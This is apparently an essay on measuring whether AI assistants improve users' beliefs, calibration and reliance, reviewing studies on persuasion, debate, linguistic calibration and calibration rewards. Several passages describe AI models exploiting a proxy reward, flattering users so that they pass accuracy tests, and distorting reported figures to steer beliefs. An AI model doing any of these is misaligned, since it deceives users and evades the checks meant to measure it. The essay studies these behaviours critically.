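This suggests that developers should measure an assistant's effect on questions with settled answers and rely on the results for similar questions that are still open. The results then depend heavily on the mix of settled questions. For example, an assistant that endorses every remedy might raise users' credence that each one works from 0.5 to 0.8. It would gain 0.3 for each remedy that works and lose 0.3 for each that doesn't. If 90% of the remedies in the test work, its expected score is +0.24 and it looks very helpful. If half of them work, it scores 0, and if 30% do, it scores −0.12. An assistant that flatters users can therefore pass a test of accuracy if the agreeable answer is correct for too many of the questions.

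This approach also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way on open questions as on settled ones, which a developer cannot fully check. The sum cannot be calculated for contested questions with no agreed answer.

### Compared with what

The formula uses the user's earlier belief as its baseline, whereas Goldman also asks which of several practices would be best for acquiring truth. For an assistant, the alternatives might be a search engine, a leaflet, a different version of the model or ten minutes of thinking. If people who read a leaflet gain 0.25 and people who use the assistant gain 0.20, the assistant has a positive score but leaves its users less well informed than the leaflet would have.

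The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about whether an assistant helps users, so anyone defending a product has a reason to choose a weak comparison. Random assignment removes one source of error by making the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, but it does not determine which alternative is relevant. Even a mediocre assistant may be a considerable improvement for someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

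### Trivial truths and lucky ones

A common objection to veritism is that many truths are not worth knowing. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2008) collects Goldman's examples, which include the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas. If more true beliefs were always better, people should memorise phone books, and assistants should recite them to users.

Goldman's restriction to topics of interest handles the phone book example, but Grimm argues that it creates a new difficulty. Suppose you idly count the specks of dust on your desk, and your careless count happens to be right. Your belief is plainly badly formed. But if we evaluate beliefs only by whether they promote valuable truths, and truths about dust have no value, there seems to be no basis for criticizing it. The philosopher Michael Lynch avoids this problem by holding that every truth has some value, however slight,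 but Grimm finds that hard to believe.

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the objection starts from the mistaken assumption that each true sentence contains one unit of truth. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter, though each can state what they know in one sentence. Likewise, a sentence about how stars form contains far more truth than one about the distance between two grains of sand. We may prefer the sentence about stars simply because it gives us more truth.

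A developer doesn't need to settle the philosophers' dispute about value, and can give trivial truths, such as phone book entries, a weight of zero. Treanor's point about counting is harder to avoid. Rewarding a model for the number of true statements in an answer, or the number a user can repeat, would encourage it to split one fact into five or pad its answers with easy facts.

The lucky dust count leads to a second objection. Suppose an assistant tells the woman that supplements in green bottles never work. Hers comes in a green bottle and doesn't work, so she ends up with a true belief and the assistant gets a perfect score. Intuitively, she is worse off than someone who reached the same belief by reading the trials. It is hard to explain why, because the value of having the truth seems to swamp any value in how she got it. Philosophers call this the swamping problem. Pritchard's *Veritism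 and Epistemic Value* presents it as a problem about why knowledge is more valuable than true belief. The paper goes on to criticise one of Goldman's replies, that a reliably formed true belief has greater value for the future.

The reply is useful for measurement, whatever its merits as philosophy. When the woman considers another remedy next month, she will probably judge it correctly if she relies on the trials, but she will do no better than chance if she relies on the bottle. The green-bottle answer will therefore score lower if the sum includes questions about other remedies, but not if it includes only the question she asked. Evaluators can avoid rewarding lucky truths by asking more questions and making them less predictable, and this begins to turn a test of true belief into a test of understanding.

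### Accuracy through altered evidence

The hardest case for the formula is an assistant that produces true beliefs by controlling what the user sees. *Assisted Perception*, by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, describes such a system for tasks like steering a simulated vehicle. People make systematic errors in these tasks, such as reacting to a delayed video image as if it were current. The system compensates by changing what people see, since it cannot change how they process it.

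Their assistant first estimates the true state of the world. It also has a model of how the user forms beliefs from observations. It then picks the observation that, according to this model, will bring her beliefs closest to its own estimate. In symbols, it chooses the observation õ that minimises

D_KL( b ‖ b_H(õ) ),

where b is the assistant's belief about the state of the world and b_H(õ) is its prediction of the user's belief after she sees õ. D_KL is the KL divergence, used here as a measure of how far the user's predicted belief is from the assistant's. When the researchers did not know a user's bias, the assistant learned it from her behaviour. After each attempt it found out what she had been trying to do, and worked out what she must have believed for her actions to make sense.

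Twelve people tried the system on four tasks. One was a video game in which players land a spacecraft and must keep it level, using an on-screen indicator of its tilt. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, and the researchers suspected that players underestimated small tilts. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt on the indicator, by an amount that differed between players. Players kept the craft significantly more level with the false indicator than with the true one. People also drove better when the assistant replaced delayed images with predicted current ones, and found their way faster when it chose which landmarks to mention. In the fourth task, people identified handwritten digits that appeared one row of pixels at a time, and they were only slightly more accurate when the assistant chose the order of the rows than when the order was random (74.2% against 71.7%).

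Reddy and colleagues measured how people performed, and they note that they could not observe whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. They could check this with simulated users, and in a simulated house the typical probability that a user gave to her true location rose from about 18% to about 49%. So there is evidence that the method helps real people act better, but the evidence that it makes beliefs more accurate comes from simulations.

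By the formula's standard, the exaggerated indicator is an improvement, provided that players end up with a better idea of the tilt. That might be worrying, because the same standard can favour a misleading report. Suppose an assistant knows that the woman only ever moves halfway towards any figure she hears. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her supplement works, and the evidence supports 30%. If the assistant reports 30%, she will end at 40%. If it reports 10%, or hides enough of the favourable trials to give that impression, she will end at 30%.

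She now has a more accurate credence but a false belief about what the trials show. If she tells a friend who takes numbers at face value that the figure is 10%, the friend's estimate will be 20 points too low. If she later learns to take figures at face value herself, the assistant's correction will mislead her too. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a user's way of forming beliefs stays fixed once the assistance begins, though they report that adaptation tended to help in practice. That assumption is mild for a game that lasts minutes, but much stronger for someone who uses an assistant for years and talks to other people about what it tells her.

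The formula already covers these costs if its list of questions includes what the trials found and what the friend believes, but the list would then have to cover a great deal. The more serious problem is that the assistant aims at its own estimate of the truth. If that estimate is wrong, the method moves the user towards the error and deprives her of the undistorted evidence that might have revealed it. An honest report of 30% leaves her less accurate on average if the assistant is right, but better able to find out if it is wrong. The risk is negligible for tilt in a video game, where the program has the true angle, but not for most of what people ask an assistant. This is a good reason to require true and representative statements even when a distorted one would produce a better belief.

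### Rewarding belief change

Checking whether users' beliefs are accurate takes a lot of work because it requires an answer key. If the assistant is usually right, developers may be tempted instead to reward it for moving users' beliefs towards what it says. They would then only have to ask users what they think before and after using the assistant.

Suppose an assistant moves every user *d* points towards its position, and its position is correct in a share *π* of conversations. Users gain *d* points of accuracy when it is right and lose *d* when it is wrong, so the average gain is (2*π* − 1) · *d*. An assistant that is right 81% of the time and moves people 10 points gives an average gain of 6.2 points. If training makes it a quarter more persuasive, so that it moves people 12.5 points, but reduces its accuracy to 70%, the average gain falls by about a fifth, to 5.0 points. The developer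 would still see a 25% rise in influence.

Training for persuasion seems to reduce accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

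The researchers tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method leaves the chatbot's model unchanged, so it applies less pressure than full reinforcement learning would. But it still uses the shortcut described above, because it selects replies by predicted belief change, regardless of truth.

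Using the reward model to select replies increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points for the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation. With selection, a small model with 8 billion parameters moved people about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect. For models that companies had already trained extensively, selection added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

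To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy:

| What changed | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
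|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

OpenAI has not published enough detail about what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o to explain the last row, so the row shows only that persuasiveness and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Instructions had a similar effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, and moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. But with the instruction to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

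The models apparently persuaded people by giving them a lot of information. The number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 such claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That implies between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, and about one across all conditions.

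The experiments don't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was, if anything, less persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no special advantage once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The inaccuracy seems to be more a by-product of saying more. A reward for belief change encourages a model to produce many claims but doesn't discourage inaccurate ones. Rewarding a crude count of facts would have pushed the models in much the same direction.

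Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' opinions on policy, which had no answer key, and checked the accuracy of what the models said. They did not measure whether participants ended up with more false beliefs, and someone could hear six false claims and forget them all. A month after talking to GPT-4o, however, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. Conversation also had 41% to 52% more effect than a written message from the same model, so an assistant trained in this way would probably influence people more than the same text on a web page.

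### When conversation makes people more accurate

Persuading someone to give up a false belief makes their beliefs more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites work by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories through detailed conversations and counterarguments tailored to each person. It also cites Schmitt and colleagues, who found that crowdworkers checking facts became almost as accurate as journalists when an AI gave them written explanations, though this doesn't show how well they would later do alone. These are gains in true belief, and they suggest that argument can change the minds of people with firm false beliefs.

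However, explanations can be just as effective at leading people to false beliefs. The same paper describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, increasing belief in false claims and reducing belief in true ones. A study can show whether people are responding to the truth or to being argued with only if the assistant sometimes argues for the wrong side.

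Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged a claim true or false and stated their confidence, discussed it with AI over three rounds, and then judged it again. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

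Rahman and colleagues report separate figures for people who began with correct answers and people who began with incorrect ones. The rows below for right and wrong advisers combine the figures for these two groups.

| What the participant heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, when it was right | 62% | 84% |
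| Single adviser, when it was wrong | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser could raise or lower people's accuracy by more than 20 points, and the two effects were almost equal. Participants responded to the arguing but had little ability to tell a good case from a bad one when they heard only one. About half of those who began with the right answer gave it up when an adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate improved accuracy less than an adviser arguing for the right answer did, but nobody had to tell the system which side was correct.

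In the study's main comparison, debate beats a single adviser by 10 points, but that lead depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. Such an adviser is a fair baseline for studying how people might supervise an AI they cannot trust, but it does not represent a normal assistant well. Based on the figures in the table, a single adviser would match debate if it were right about 70% of the time and beat it if it were right more often, assuming people reacted to a more reliable adviser as they did to this one. If that is roughly correct, a developer whose model is right 95% of the time on some subject would serve users poorly by staging a debate about it. Presenting the strongest case on each side would offer users real protection on subjects where the model is often wrong, or where nobody knows how often it is wrong.

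For participants with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after talking to a single adviser. For sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the advantage for participants with mainstream views came from abandoning fewer correct answers, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among people who began both wrong and highly confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% did so after talking to a single adviser, but that difference could also be due to chance.

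Only 68 people contributed the almost 900 sessions, so the results reflect the habits of a fairly small group. Participants also gave their final judgements at the end of each session, when the arguments were fresh. If the gain in accuracy faded as fast as the changes in political opinion did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, 7 points would shrink to about 3 within a month.

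## Calibrated confidence

Goldman's measure gives an assistant credit for every point by which it moves a user's credence towards the truth. When the evidence is mixed, this rewards more certainty than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. A user who believes it with 70% confidence scores 0.70 if it is true and 0.30 if it is false, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A user who is certain of it scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so her expected score is 0.70. A model trained on this measure would learn to push users to 100% on anything more likely than not. At this level of evidence, three in ten of the claims they were certain of would be false.

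### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring the error. If *q* is the user's credence, and *a* is 1 when the claim turns out true and 0 when it turns out false, her loss is (*q* − *a*)², and a lower loss is better. The certain user loses nothing 70% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, an expected loss of 0.30. The user at 70% expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, so she now does better. In general, if the evidence supports a probability *p*, the expected loss is

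*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term reflects how unpredictable the claim is, and nobody can reduce it without better evidence. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a user does best on average by reporting the probability that the evidence supports.

The log score is another proper scoring rule. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the user gave to what turned out to be true. Developers use the same penalty to train reward models.

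| User's credence, when the evidence supports 70% | Expected credence in the truth (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. Under the log loss, someone who gave the truth a 0.1% chance loses 6.9, about as much as she would lose in total on 65 true claims she held with 90% confidence.

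A developer can compute either score knowing only which claims turned out true, without first establishing that 70% was the right figure. But the developer needs many claims. On any single claim, the user who is certain has a 70% chance of scoring better than the user who is 70% confident, and it takes about 40 independent claims of this kind to distinguish the second user's advantage from chance.

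Under a proper score, an assistant also gets credit for reducing a user's overconfidence. Suppose a user starts out 90% confident in a claim and the assistant brings her down to the 70% that the evidence supports. Her expected Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21. By Goldman's measure, the same conversation would count as a harm, because her expected credence in the truth falls from 0.66 to 0.58.

### Calibration without information

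A forecaster can be calibrated and still tell people nothing useful. Suppose three of ten patients are ill. One doctor knows only the overall rate and says 30% for each patient. She is calibrated, because 30% of those patients are ill, and her Brier score is 0.21. A second doctor examines the patients and says 60% for five of them, three of whom are ill, and 0% for the other five, who are all healthy. The second doctor is also calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.12, and only her forecasts help anyone decide whom to treat.

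Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that this difference becomes visible:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how common the illness is, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every doctor. Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of ill patients in the group that received it. Despite its name, reliability measures error, and zero is perfect. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of ill patients and the overall rate. For the doctor who examined her patients, both groups' shares are 0.3 away from the overall rate, so her resolution is 0.09. The table adds a third doctor, who does the same examination but says 90% where her colleague says 60%.

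| Forecasts | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% for five, 0% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% for five, 0% for five | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.165 |

The overconfident doctor still does better than the one who says 30% for everybody. Anyone who discovers that her 90% means 60% can correct her forecasts and make them as good as her colleague's. A flat 30% can't be corrected this way because it contains no information about which patients are ill.

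Many AI studies report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps. Like reliability, ECE is zero for the doctor who says 30% for everybody. An assistant trained only to minimise users' ECE might tell every customer how often supplements work in general. It is safer to train on a proper score and report reliability and resolution separately.

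### Scoring what a reader takes from a paragraph

Assistants mostly write paragraphs that contain many claims, some hedged with words like "probably", and no single number describes how confident the whole text is. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead scored the forecasts that a reader makes after reading the text. A user asks for a paragraph *z*, later meets a question *x* on the same subject, and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. Band and colleagues call this step the reader function, *f*(*x*, *z*). For example, a doctor who has read a clinical note might assign 20% to condition A and 80% to condition B.

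Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts. The same text could therefore be calibrated for a reader who takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% but not for one who takes it to mean 95%. Ideally, they would have rewarded the model for the decisions people went on to make, but it is hard to trace a decision back to a paragraph. They used forecasts instead, partly because calibrated forecasts let people estimate in advance how well a way of deciding will work out.

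They trained Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta, using trivia questions with known answers. Another language model had turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its topic.

The first stage, summary distillation, taught the model to express confidence. For each request, the researchers had the original model write eight paragraphs. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, then merged them into one and stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same author, the summary might put that author at 75%. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly, so that one paragraph conveyed the doubt that had previously shown up only as disagreement between several paragraphs.

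The second stage was reinforcement learning with a log-score reward:

R = ln *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ,

where the subscript picks out the reader's probability for the correct answer *y*. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 75% on the correct answer, the reward is −0.29. If she puts 5% on it, the reward is −3.00. The model often doesn't know which answer is correct, so its best policy is to spread its confidence over the candidates as its knowledge warrants.

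Band and colleagues built a surrogate reader from two smaller models, because consulting a person, or even Claude 2, about every paragraph would have been too slow and expensive. One model lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the other assigns a probability to each. Both learned from forecasts Claude 2 made when told to rely on the paragraph and ignore what it knew about the answer.

### How a model could exploit the surrogate reader

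The surrogate reader is a proxy, and a model trained against it with reinforcement learning will learn to exploit its weaknesses. One obvious weakness is that it estimates each answer's probability separately, so the total can exceed 100%. A paragraph that led it to give 90% to each of three rival answers would score −0.11 whichever of them was correct, although such beliefs are incoherent. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted λ times the gap between the total and 1, with λ set to 5, so the penalty for a total of 270% is 8.5 points.

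They also proved that any λ above 1 keeps the reward proper. Multiplying every probability by a factor *Z* greater than 1 raises the log score by ln *Z* but adds a penalty of λ(*Z* − 1). Since ln *Z* is never larger than *Z* − 1, the penalty always exceeds the gain.

Their other precautions were more practical. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its state after summary distillation. They also added a constant to the reward, which they found reduced exploitation during training even though it does not change which paragraph scores best. Finally, they took the five versions of the model with the highest surrogate scores, had Claude 2 read paragraphs from each, and kept the version with the lowest ECE.

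That last step catches errors unique to the surrogate, but not errors it shares with Claude 2, which supplied the surrogate's training examples and was also the reader in the automated tests. Tests with human readers were therefore important, because if Claude 2 consistently misread some phrase, the model could have benefited from the misreading at every stage without anyone noticing.

### What the training achieved

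Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama 2 that they trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Trained for correct answers | Summary distillation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, automated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
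| School and college science, automated reader | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, automated reader | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, automated check of each claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The comparison with the model trained for correct answers makes the method look somewhat better than it is. That model expressed no doubt, so the researchers counted its confidence as 100%, and its ECE in the question-answering tests therefore equals its error rate. Human readers also took its paragraphs as fully confident. Much of the improvement thus comes from expressing any uncertainty at all, and summary distillation alone achieves most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then removed about a third of the remaining calibration error on trivia and also made the answers more accurate.

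The model achieved this while varying its stated confidence widely between answers, and on trivia that confidence stayed close to the actual share of correct answers across the range. The results weakened on subjects far from the training questions. On biomedical questions, readers' confidence was still off by 34 points on average.

The biographies show that a model can also score well by making vaguer claims, which are more likely to be true but teach the reader less. Even after summary distillation alone, the model was more accurate than the one trained for correct answers, which Band and colleagues attribute to its making more claims that were correct but less precise. For example, a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne included the certain but nearly empty claim that he had profoundly influenced Formula 1.

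The human results are encouraging, but they come from selected and instructed readers. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers, picked the 15 best performers, and later dropped five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude 2's. They told the workers to interpret the paragraphs literally. For each of about 1,000 questions, the workers saw the correct answer along with the paragraphs, and reported how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right. This shows that careful people can recognize the confidence a paragraph is meant to express, but not what an ordinary user, with her own opinions and no answer key, would come to believe after reading it.

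Basing the reward on a literal reader, who takes every figure at face value, does encourage honest numbers. If the evidence supports 30%, the best figure to report is 30%. For the woman who moves only halfway towards any figure, a reward based on her actual credence would favour reporting 10% instead, even with a proper scoring rule. The drawback of using the literal reader is that the reward no longer measures what she believes.

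### Rewarding a model for knowing when it is right

A simpler approach is to leave the reader out and score the model's confidence in its own answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers usually train such models by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also earns 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from the researchers' university (MIT EECS), Damani concludes that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

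In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, while a wrong answer stated at 90% earns −0.81 and a wrong answer stated at 10% earns −0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing under this reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in them. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by stating *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct.

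The log score lacks this property here. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence earns an expected 0.50 for correctness and loses 0.69 on the log score, for a total of −0.19. Writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would learn to write nonsense whenever it was unsure. Band and colleagues could use the log score safely because their reward depends on the probability that the reader gives to the *correct* answer. A nonsense paragraph leaves that probability near zero, however little confidence the model expresses.

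Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was warranted on those questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. "Discrimination" below is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

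| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

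The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had an error rate of 37% and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE it would have if it claimed certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated this calibration error on familiar questions, while accuracy fell by about one point. It also improved discrimination, so the model's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers to doubt. On a set of mathematics tests, a model trained on mathematics problems had an ECE of 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward.

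Two facts make the result less dramatic. Training a separate model to judge the answers achieves most of the same improvement on familiar questions, though it requires running two large models. On unfamiliar subjects, an ECE of 0.21 is still large, because a user who took the model's confidence figures at face value would be off by about 21 percentage points on average.

RLCR may also reduce accuracy more than it first appeared to. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on three models trained on mathematics problems. Compared with right-or-wrong rewards, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for a Llama model. On other subjects, ECE with RLCR was between 0.20 and 0.28, roughly half that with right-or-wrong rewards.

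These losses don't contradict the proof, which describes the best possible policy, not what a model learns in a limited amount of training. Lee and Lee were also comparing RLCR with their own rival method, so they had less reason to tune RLCR carefully. In their method, the model reports its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Training penalises differences between the two when the answer is correct, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and reduced ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19.

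RLCR does not need a simulated reader, so the model has none to exploit. But its reward concerns the model's knowledge of its own answers. The stated confidence can help a user only if she sees it and believes it, and even then she may accept wrong answers or reject right ones. She may also want to become a better judge herself, and the most accurate confidence figure is not always the most useful one for that.

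### A miscalibrated display that improved people's calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on 300 people without medical training. Participants looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. In the final phase they worked without the AI or any feedback. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in that phase, which gave them a reason to report honest probabilities.

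The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and each participant saw its predictions in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from people's probability judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

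| What participants saw | Reliability (calibration error), before and after | Resolution, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | .063 → .041 | .058 → .068 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | .062 → .068 | .059 → .061 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Labels only | .067 → .067 | .047 → .052 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its improvement was clearly larger than the change in either other group. All three groups became slightly more accurate. The cautious group's gain in resolution was not clearly larger than the others'.

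Participants were far too confident at the start. Almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. Adding up the components of the Brier score gives roughly 0.255 for the cautious group at the start, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and about 0.22 by the end. This group was still overconfident after seeing the AI, but less so than before. On the researchers' fitted curve, when they gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast, the real chance was about 68% before they saw the AI and about 76% afterwards.

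They seem to have learned to be less extreme in general rather than to recognise which cells were hard to judge. In the example of the ten patients, they moved some way from the doctor who says 90% towards the one who says 60%, without getting better at picking out the patients who are ill. Hegeman and colleagues checked this by correcting the judgements for each person's overall level of confidence. The corrected judgements became only slightly more informative, and the two groups that saw probabilities gained no obvious advantage over the group that saw labels.

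This helps explain why the recalibrated display failed. Its near-certainty was justified for a classifier that was right 94% of the time, but not for a novice who was right 70% of the time. People who already tended to give extreme answers saw the AI do the same and kept giving them. The cautious display happened to show confidence closer to what their own skill justified. By the same reasoning, it might do nothing for well-calibrated people and could worsen the calibration of underconfident people, but the experiment did not test this.

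The result does not mean that assistants should understate their confidence. Someone who wants to know whether a cell is a blast is better off with the recalibrated figure, whose reliability score was .005, compared with .036 for the cautious one (lower is better). Hegeman and colleagues say that their findings do not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They suggest keeping the accurate probability available and openly labelling any version altered for teaching. For a developer designing a reward, the timing of the test matters as well as the scoring rule. People's later unaided judgements had better Brier scores with the cautious display, but their beliefs while looking at the AI's figure would probably score better with the recalibrated one.

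The evidence comes from one narrow visual task, with novices recruited online and a single classifier at one level of accuracy. The final phase took place in the same roughly hour-long session, so nobody knows whether participants were still better calibrated a week later. The researchers also didn't test whether people became more careful about anything other than white blood cells. An assistant that discusses supplements in prose differs in many ways from a percentage beside an image, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large a similar effect would be with such an assistant.

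## Better decisions and well-placed trust

A woman who correctly gives her supplement a 30% chance of working still has to decide whether to keep taking it. Calibrated confidence helps with that decision, but people don't always act on what they believe. A developer who cares about what users do can define the benefit as the improvement in their choices:

benefit = value of the choice made with the assistant − value of the choice she would have made without it.

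Value here means how well the choice serves the user's own aims. In the simplest case, the assistant gives an answer that is either right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong answers and "under-reliance" for rejecting right ones.

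### What the acceptance rate hides

Suppose three people each ask an assistant the same 100 questions, and it answers 80 of them correctly.

| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Total accepted | Appropriate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 68 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 92 |
| Chloe | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

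Ana and Ben accept the same number of answers, but Ana is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, while Ben rejects most of the wrong ones. The total of appropriate outcomes can also be misleading. Chloe accepts everything without thinking and still gets a higher total than Ana, because the assistant is usually right. To see whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, a developer has to look at the acceptance rate for each separately.

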